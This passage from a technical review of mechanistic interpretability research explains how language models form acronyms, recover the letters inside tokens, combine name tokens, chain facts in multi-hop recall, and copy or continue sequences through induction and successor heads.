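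The graph also predicts where in the network a word has its effect. The features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues reversed each "Analytics" feature from layer 1 up to a chosen end layer, then repeated this with later and later end layers. They expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, which matches the graph. The effect shrinks partly because constrained patching keeps the "say" features from responding once the patch covers their layers. The layer where the shrinking starts is more informative, because it shows where the intermediate features act.

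### What the tokeniser changes

GPT-2 writes "C", "K" and "L" in three separate runs and never needs to represent "CKL" as a whole. The 18-layer model has to determine D, A and G in one run, before it has written any of them. In principle it could do this by addition. If "Digital" raises the score of every token that starts with D, "Analytics" every token with A in second place, and "Group" every token with G in third place, "dag" gets all three boosts. The graph does contain direct edges like these from each word to the answer. The "say DA_" and "say DAG" features add a step that responds to combinations of letters. García-Carrasco and colleagues found no such step in GPT-2, where the MLPs did not matter.

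The two tasks also differ in how much spelling they require. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words whose initial was a separate token, so GPT-2 only had to find and copy it. In the other task, "Digital" is a single token, so the model must have learned that it begins with D. It must also have learned how the token it writes, "dag", is spelled, because the token's entry doesn't show its letters.

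GPT-2 can also form acronyms from words that are each one token, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". In a follow-up study using such words, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found that heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 again mattered most for the third letter. The failures the researchers generated were concentrated on words beginning with A and S, for which head 10.10 tended to promote Q. The same heads can evidently extract an initial from a whole word, though less reliably for some letters.

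### How a model knows the letters inside a token

A token's embedding contains some of its spelling. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, showed that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa hold enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies exactly. Neither model had been shown which characters its tokens contain.

First letters are the easiest to recover. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Probes on the embeddings identified it with over 80% accuracy in three of the models, but were less accurate for each later letter. In the fourth, Amber-6.7B, which has the smallest vocabulary, the probes did poorly even on the first letter. To spell the rest of a word, the models rebuilt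 the letters in their middle and upper layers. In Llama 3 8B, probe accuracy jumped just before the halfway point. In three of the models, the jump came at the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled.

An acronym needs only initials, so a model can produce one without most of this reconstruction. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that initials are available by default. They trained probes on 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while the models read a sentence that mentioned a word but asked nothing about it. In every model, probes on the word's own tokens predicted its first letter better than a guess based on its length and its unordered set of letters. Just over half of this signal was already in the embedding, and the signal was no stronger in larger models.

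Acharya and colleagues also read the last position of the prompt, where the model would answer. Most of the first-letter signal there remained when they deleted the question. Asking for the last letter, by contrast, added a signal in the later half of the network, and this signal was stronger in larger models.

The two studies differ on how accessible the letters are. Hiraoka and Inui could not extract letters from the embeddings with a linear probe and needed a nonlinear one, but a linear probe worked for Acharya and colleagues. This may be because Hiraoka and Inui tested only single-token words, while Acharya and colleagues excluded each test word from the probe's training data but not the pieces that made it up. As they acknowledge, their probe may sometimes have matched a familiar piece instead of decoding its spelling. For multi-token words, *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that information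 about the letters of the whole word rises sharply at the last token within the first two or three layers.

Training text rarely spells words out, which raises the separate question of how embeddings come to encode letters. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered versions of the same web text, then tested whether a probe could use a token's embedding to tell if the token contained a given letter. With normal training text, the probe scored 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

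Part of this comes from the tokeniser. Common tokenisers build tokens by merging pairs of letters in a fixed order of priority. If the pair "bc" comes before "cd", then "abcd" may become "a" and "bcd". If "cd" comes first, it may become "ab" and "cd". A token's neighbours therefore give clues about the letters at its edges. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the text at random, the probe still scored 58.2%. When they removed the merges by using whole words as tokens, its score fell to exactly 50%.

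Spelling rules also give clues to a token's letters. Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on pieces from inside words, whose letters depend on the preceding piece, but only 50.1% on pieces that start a word. With an ordinary tokeniser, it scored 75.3% on short tokens that start a word. The tokeniser's merging order therefore seems to be an important source of information about the letters in these tokens, which are the ones that matter in an acronym.

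Models also learn letters from what words mean and how they function. When each token was a whole word, the probe still scored 61.2% on models trained on real text. Many words that start with "sl", such as "slip" and "slide", have related meanings, and endings such as "-ed" mark grammatical roles. Stripping word endings from the training text lowered the probe's score by three to four points. When Sato and Sasano consistently replaced each word with a random string, which preserved the grammar but broke any link between meaning and spelling, the score fell to 50%. These were small models trained on English, and the web text may also have contained some explicit spellings, so larger models could rely on other sources.

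A designer could also give the model the letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) averages each token's usual embedding with one built from up to 16 bytes of its spelling and their positions. Itzhak and Levy had earlier added spelling information and found that the model learned to predict text at almost the same rate as without it, which suggests that ordinary training already teaches the model most of the spelling that prediction requires.

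The evidence above all comes from probes, but there is also causal evidence for first letters, from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined features from sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into sparsely active features much as a transcoder does for MLPs. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature hurt the answer far more than removing any other feature. This effect vanished when the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the feature, so the feature for the word also carried its first letter.

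The three "Digital" features in the DAG graph, which all feed the same later features, may work in the same way. The graph has no separate "starts with D" feature between them and the features that promote D, but the model may still have one. Chanin and colleagues showed that training for sparsity favours merging a general feature into a specific one, because one active feature then replaces two. Transcoder training also penalises active features, so it could hide a step through the same kind of merging.

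### The role of "National"

In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Its initial is already written, but something must make the model continue with the D of "Digital" instead of writing N again. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by influencing which words attention heads attend to. Their graph leaves this influence out, so it also doesn't explain how the model matches each of the other words to its place in the acronym.

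In GPT-2, letter mover heads use the last written letter to find the next word. The "N" might likewise direct attention to the words after "National" in the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions cannot test this directly because they hold attention patterns fixed. Researchers could instead replace the "N" with another letter and patch the residual stream at its position, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did when they changed "CK" to "BJ".

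## Recalling facts about named people and places

A tokeniser usually splits a name into several tokens, none of which identifies the person or place on its own. "Michael" could begin thousands of names, and "Jordan" is also a country, so a model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall which sport Michael Jordan plays. Researchers call this step detokenization.

### Combining the pieces of a name

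A token can draw only on earlier ones, so a model often can't identify a name until its last token. At " Jackson", for example, an attention head has to find the first name and bring information from it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the first layer of GPT-2 has weights suited to this. They didn't run the model on any text. Instead, they split the formula for its attention scores into separate terms, one of which depends on the two tokens involved:

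T = e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, W is the head's combined query-key matrix, and σ_i and σ_j come from the layer's rescaling step. For " Jackson", the three earlier tokens with the highest values in one head were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Other terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, the two kinds of term direct attention to nearby tokens that could belong to the same name.

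Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace what happens next, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They artificially split words that the tokeniser stores as one token, then compared the model's representations of the split and intact words near the end of the network. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" and "poor", but 0.48 for "err" + "or" and "error". Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

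Busigin and Pinter then paired good splits with bad ones that shared a token. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from what attention brings from the first piece. The researchers copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across such pairs, this closed an average of 53% of the gap between the two results. "Folder" and "food" share their first piece, "fo", so attention brings nearly the same information in both. For pairs like these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position.

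Early attention also carries information between ordinary neighbouring words, but the effect was much smaller. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The model needed more layers for longer words. It had mostly combined two pieces by layer 2 and six pieces by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information to the last.

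Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different speeds. Models that use RoPE, a method that gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took one to five layers. Models that learn an embedding for each absolute position took five to ten.

The experiment needs an intact word for comparison, so it covers only words that also exist as single tokens, which most full names don't. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles words and names that always take several tokens.

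In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to read the current token and its neighbours from each position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. Earlier tokens in a name, such as "Star", did not show this drop. The same drop occurred in words made of several tokens. The researchers interpret it as a trace of the model replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

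When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't read. Erasure was also an unreliable guide to which sequences a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out such sequences from Wikipedia articles. Names or multi-token words made up 45% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b but only 5% of those from Llama-3-8b.

### What the last token of a name contains

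Much research on factual recall assumes that the last token of a name comes to represent the whole entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by having models write a full name from one internal vector. They took the vector at the name's last token and fed it back into the same model as if it were a token embedding. They placed a second vector next to it, which they had trained to prompt the model to write out the name, and left the model's weights unchanged.

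The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so they were not simply good at recalling whatever tokens came before. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length in tokens.

When the researchers also supplied the original text, the success rate for Microsoft's Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93%, because the model could copy the name from the text. They conclude that, contrary to the usual assumption, the last token doesn't generally store the entire name. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in the name worked better than using only the last token's vector, although averaging raw embeddings could lose the tokens' order. For example, "ITALY" came out as "YALIT".

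This is a weaker challenge to research on factual recall than it may seem. The test required the exact wording, so it counted "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC". To test what the vectors convey about an entity, Morand and colleagues also trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's. The map gave the right country 74% of the time with unmodified last-token vectors, and less often with vectors averaged over all the name's tokens. The last token may therefore be the best single place to look for facts about an entity, even if it doesn't fully record how to write the name.

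These results are compatible with token erasure. Once a model has identified a well-known film from "Star" and "Wars", it no longer needs to store the two tokens separately, because it can regenerate them from the film's identity. This would be harder for rare names, and Morand and colleagues found most failures there.

### Two paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the attribution graph. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

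Neither path needs to settle the answer alone. With invented numbers for what each adds to the logits, the result could look like this:

| Possible next word | From the request for a sport | From the name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| football | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Chicago | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model answers "basketball" because both paths support it. Suppressing the features for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the answer's logit but a comparatively small effect on the other group of features. If the two groups formed a chain, suppressing the first should also have weakened the second. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the answer also had a large effect, which confirms that the path from the name has an intermediate step.

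With attention patterns held fixed, however, the experiments would miss a connection in which the word "sport" helps direct attention to the name.

The box labelled "Michael Jordan" in the published diagram also simplifies a complicated process. It groups a feature for the two-token name with features for "Michael", other celebrities and unrelated things. One of its features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The feature for the full name is in layer 1, this model's first layer with an MLP, so the model starts to combine the two tokens as early as an MLP could. But recognising the player seems to involve many features, some of which have other uses.

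### From Dallas to Austin

The Dallas prompt requires two facts, one more than the Michael Jordan prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote capitals in general. The Texas and capital features then jointly activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by grouping the features before measuring any effects, then suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but left the features that promote capitals in general mostly unchanged, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the general capital features and the Austin features, but not the Texas features. When the general capital features were suppressed, the model wrote something other than a capital.

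The model also uses a shortcut alongside this route, in which Dallas features promote "Austin" directly. It could have learned this association from texts that mention the two cities together, without using the state. Combined with the request for a capital, the association would be enough to answer this question correctly.

An active Texas feature is weak evidence for the two-step route. Dallas is strongly associated with Texas, so the feature could be active whether or not the model uses it to find the capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland gives stronger evidence. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut still favoured "Austin", but the model answered "Sacramento".

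The suppression tests make it less likely that the California features promoted "Sacramento" regardless of the question, because weakening "capital" weakened the Austin features even though the Texas features remained active. But the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes to a normal answer, since the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They also tried replacements other than California, and the ones that needed stronger activation to change the answer were not US states.

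The two-step route suggests that a model should identify Texas in earlier layers and Austin in later ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* calls this the "hop-aligned circuit" hypothesis, where a hop is one fact in the chain, and argues that it doesn't fully explain how models behave. The paper found that models can sometimes recall the later fact directly. Haiku's shortcut may be an example, and a question may have several such routes at once.

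### Excluding memorised answers

Swaps require access to a model's activations, and each one tests a single prompt. Studies of many questions usually rely on the model's answers, so they need questions that a shortcut can't solve. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training data. This would exclude the Dallas question, since many texts mention both Dallas and Austin. On the remaining questions, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Results for one kind of middle step may therefore be weak evidence about another.

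A stricter method is to teach the model invented facts, because the answer to a question about them can't have been in its original training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This success is strong evidence that models can perform the intermediate step. The failure is harder to interpret, because a model may store facts learned during brief fine-tuning differently from those learned throughout its original training.

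*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models generalise well when the second hop stays within what their training covered, but fail outside it even if they have learned both facts. A likely reason is the order of the layers. When a prompt names Texas, the model can start retrieving its capital in the first layers. In the Dallas question, the model represents Texas only after some layers have run, so it can't use facts stored only in those layers. The paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the same layers more than once so that the second pass can retrieve the capital after the first has identified Texas.

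Combining facts also seems to emerge late in training, even in models that recall single facts reliably. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years. They answered correctly at least 99% of the time when one step was enough, but most did little better than guessing when they had to go through an unstated intermediate person. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

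### How many steps current models can chain

Larger models do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models that had to answer without writing out a chain of thought. A typical question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt linked unrelated facts, so that models were unlikely to have memorised the combination, and chose templates with many possible answers, so that guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The dataset also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. Detokenization would then retrieve Johnson directly, and the question would require one hop fewer than it seemed to.

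Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. The older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%, and no model did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are for prompts followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the model more token positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt discouraged it indirectly and discarded answers that came with reasoning. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

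OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can chain more steps. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One set of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears. Subramani then made the capital progressively harder to identify:

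| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact to the chain. The difference between the two middle rows is small enough to be due to chance, but adding the last fact clearly made the question harder for Astra. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol. The questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely, but Astra could have skipped a step in some of them through a direct association.

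*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra got a perfect score on a lookup benchmark with chains of up to ten hops, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This doesn't mean Astra can recall ten linked facts, because following links can be much easier than remembering them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered over 75% of four-hop questions, but no model could reliably answer such questions from memory.

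Subramani suspects that Astra owes its longer chains to a looped architecture, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Raschka, writing the same month, treated reports about Astra's architecture as rumours. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence rather than looping. We can't settle this from Astra's answers alone. Someone with access to its activations could replace its representation of the river or the inventor partway through the chain, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, and check whether the element changes to match.

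## Repeating a name and continuing an ordered list

To complete the Dallas prompt, a model has to recall facts from its training. Other completions depend mainly on a pattern in the prompt. If a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the next word is probably "Sue", even if this aunt never appeared in the model's training data. If a text lists February, March and April, the next month is probably May. The model can copy "Sue" from earlier in the text, but "May" hasn't appeared yet, so the model has to work it out from the months already listed. In both cases attention heads have to find the right earlier tokens, and attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns can't show how the heads find them.

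### How an induction head copies a name

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Mary Sue" and later "Mary" again. Two heads in different layers complete the name:

1. At "Sue", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "Mary" and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The stream at "Sue" now holds information about both tokens.
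2. At the second "Mary", an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token.
3. The head compares this query with a key from every earlier position. The keys describe the token before each position, so the key at "Sue" matches "Mary".
4. The head attends to "Sue", and its OV part copies that token, which raises the logit of "Sue".

The part of the attention score that does the matching is

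score(i, j) = e_iᵀ W e_{j−1}

Here i is the current position, j is an earlier one, and e_{j−1} is the embedding of the token just before j. The matrix W gives a high score when the tokens at i and j−1 are the same. A head in the first layer can't do this matching because its key at "Sue" contains no information about the preceding token. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for this arrangement, in which one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the marker at the start of the text and has little effect.

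To test this account, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though knowledge of which words usually go together was no help. In every induction head, the weight matrices for matching and copying also had mostly positive eigenvalues, roughly as expected of matrices that map tokens to themselves.

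### Copying a whole name at once

Some heads copy a long name one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that seem to copy a whole name or word at once, which they call concept induction heads. They searched for these heads in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random tokens again. At the last token before the name would reappear, they patched in the output of one head at a time. They then measured the probability of the name's second token, which the model predicts one position later.

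A head that raises this probability probably carries more than the next token. With random tokens instead of names, the largest such effects were at least three times smaller. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attended to "window" and concept induction heads to "ane". This fits the earlier evidence that the last token of a name is a good place to find information about the whole entity.

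The researchers then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages. Without its main concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating a list of words or giving their synonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without its main token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, writing "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines". The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. A model with damaged token heads may therefore still be able to repeat a well-known name, but probably not an invented one.

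### Why a head attends to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attributions to explain this. The method splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position (the query side) and one at the attended position (the key side).

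The researchers start with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. These describe the stream at the query position q and the key position k as sums of active features:

x_q = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + ε_q
x_k = Σ_j a′_j v_j + b + ε_k

The numbers a_i and a′_j are feature activations, and each v is the direction of one feature. The constant b is a bias, and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. The head's score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK combines its query and key weights. Multiplying out the sums gives

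score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms involving b and ε

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar formula that also divides by the square root of the head's size. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the features on each side when the other side is held fixed. Doubling an "aunt" feature at either position doubles every term that includes it. The terms add up to the exact score, so researchers can rank them by size to see which pairs of features matter.

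They also need to know which heads to examine. For each edge between a source feature s and a target feature t, Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading, the amount that head h contributes:

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices, and the last factor is the attention between the two positions. In a transcoder graph, two features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. With features at every layer, an edge passes through only one attention layer, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph may apply only to the prompt being studied.

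In the Sally example, the heads that copied the name seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by carrying information forward from the first "Aunt". These other heads had high attention scores when a feature for first names was active at "Sally" and a feature for titles that come before a name was active at "Aunt". The mechanism has the same two stages as the one in the small model, but it matches kinds of words as well as identical tokens. The same design would work for any property the keys describe, including rhyme.

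To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of those heads' attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The result is good evidence that the features guided the heads' attention, since the intervention didn't directly change what the heads would copy. They suspect they had to change so many heads because others compensate. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

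With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", the model completes the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The main feature pairs behind the attention to "Sue" could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Query side, at the second "Mary" | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Kamath and colleagues found two strong interactions like those on the diagonal, and no strong contributions from the other two pairs. If the head matched only a single blend of the two properties, multiplying the entries on each diagonal would give equal products. Here the products are 6 and 0.02, so the head must make at least two separate matches. The real example had other matches too, including a general tendency to attend to names. Suppressing the "Mary" match alone might therefore leave the head attending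 to "Sue".

### Comparisons inside attention

QK attributions also help explain the multiple-choice problem, which frozen attention leaves unexplained. Haiku chose option B, 1945, for a question about the end of the Second World War. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attended to that option because "correct answer" features were active on it. Weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

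Some heads seem to compare two things directly. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended strongly when the colour matched the fruit, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

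### What an attention score leaves out

How much attention a token receives depends on the scores at every position, because softmax normalizes across them. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions. If "Sally" scores 3 and the other token scores 1, "Sally" receives 88% of the attention. If both score 3, "Sally" receives 50%, although the explanation of its own score is unchanged. QK attributions also cover the other positions and include negative terms, but researchers have to search them by hand for what matters.

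The formula also leaves out any effect of position that isn't in the residual stream, such as distance in models that use RoPE. If a text mentions several people with titles, distance may help a name attend to the nearest title, but Kamath and colleagues leave this question open. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the QK weights themselves into parts and includes the RoPE term in the interaction between each pair, so a pair's contribution can vary with distance.

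A list of feature pairs explains little if it is long, but there is some evidence that few pairs matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that the interactions were quite sparse, and in one example a single pair was much stronger than any other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead compares how queries and keys vary together when a property is present and when it is absent. This recovers the part of the query-key space that represents the property.

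A single behaviour may also be spread over many heads, so "the induction head" is often shorthand for a group of them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

One response is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a version that had sparse attention. In the sparse version, explaining 90% of the attention effects across ten attribution graphs took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. These simpler explanations apply to the altered model, and the original may work differently.

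### Heads that produce the next item

An induction head can't continue "February, March, April" by copying, because "May" isn't in the prompt. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one. Their test set had eight families of tokens: numbers up to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. Sunday led back to Monday and December to January, but the other lists ended at their last item.

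To see what a head does to a token t, the researchers calculated

logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

Read from right to left, this expression takes the token's embedding, passes it through the model's first MLP and the head's OV part, and converts the result into logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" receives a higher logit than any other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a successor head is one that scores above half. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

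This test assumes that the head is already attending to the right token, so it doesn't show how the model finds the latest item in a list. It also compares each answer only with others in the same family, so a head could pass the test on "Monday" even if it gave "second" a higher logit than "Tuesday".

Gould and colleagues then examined how one head in Pythia-1.4B could increment both months and numbers. They proposed that the model represents a list item as the sum of its place in the list and the family it belongs to:

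representation of "February" = (second place) + (month)

The researchers trained two linear maps to separate a token's place in its sequence from its family, then combined the place of one token with the family of another. The result decoded to the right token for every pair they had kept out of training. The maps also worked for most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. The exceptions were I, V and X, which are also letters; the maps treated V as 22, its place in the alphabet. However, the successor head didn't always produce the next item when given these combined representations. The separation may leave out something the head needs, or include something that disrupts it.

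They also found features for the last digit of an item's position in its sequence. One was active for "2", "32", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained on numbers to identify this digit was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven families. When the researchers removed the "5" feature from "fifth" and added the "7" feature, the head favoured "eighth", as it would for "seventh".

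These edits were less reliable elsewhere. When the new digit was higher than the old one, they worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53% for months. Lowering the digit worked much worse because the head is generally biased towards later items over earlier ones. The method also failed to steer days or letters. The shared features therefore explain only part of what the head does.

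Gould and colleagues also ran Pythia on 128 passages of ordinary text. Producing successors accounted for 38% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions. The name "successor head" describes only part of what the head does, because it also helped complete acronyms, for example by promoting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (".

### From February, March and April to May

A successor head needs other components to find the list and attend to its latest item. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) traced these steps in GPT-2 Small. One of their prompts listed three people born in February, March and April, and ended with "Madison was born in". They used the same template with numerals and number words, for a total of 4,608 prompts.

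To find the circuit, they replaced components one at a time with their average activations on prompts whose items were in random order. They kept a component if replacing it brought performance below 80% of the intact model's. Performance was the logit of the correct answer minus that of the latest item, here "May" minus "April". This measures whether the model moves on to the next item instead of repeating the latest one, but not whether it prefers a month to a number.

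Four attention heads and one MLP had the clearest roles. The last three columns give the performance lost when each was removed:

| Component | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.5 | Links items of the same kind | 28% | 19% | Not reported |
| Head 4.4 | Links items that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Head 7.11 | Carries information about the list to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
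| Head 9.1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes what follows | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| MLP 9 | Produces most of the final answer | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% |

To continue a list of months, the model has to separate the months from names and other words. Lan and colleagues gave it a text with months in order and numerals in random order. In attention head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals, so the head seems to group similar items whether or not they form a sequence.

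**Recognising the order.** In head 4.4, the months still attended to one another, but the shuffled numerals did not. This suggests that the head responds to the order of items as well as their type. Head 7.11 then appears to carry this information to the last token, from which it attends more to recent items than to earlier ones. The evidence for these roles is mostly where the heads attend. The ablations confirm that the heads matter, but not that their outputs represent the items being in order.

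At the last token, head 9.1 attends strongly only to "April". The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer directly into logits. For most prompts, the right answer became the top prediction only after MLP 9. They therefore think this MLP is mainly responsible for producing the next item, while head 9.1 may strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

Head 9.1 behaves like a successor head for numbers. Its five most promoted tokens included the next number for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97, and for 91% of number words. But it doesn't seem to promote months at all. For "August", its top three tokens were two forms of "eighth" and "ninth". It turned a month into the next ordinal, as in "February" to "third", 31% of the time, and no other head in the model did this.

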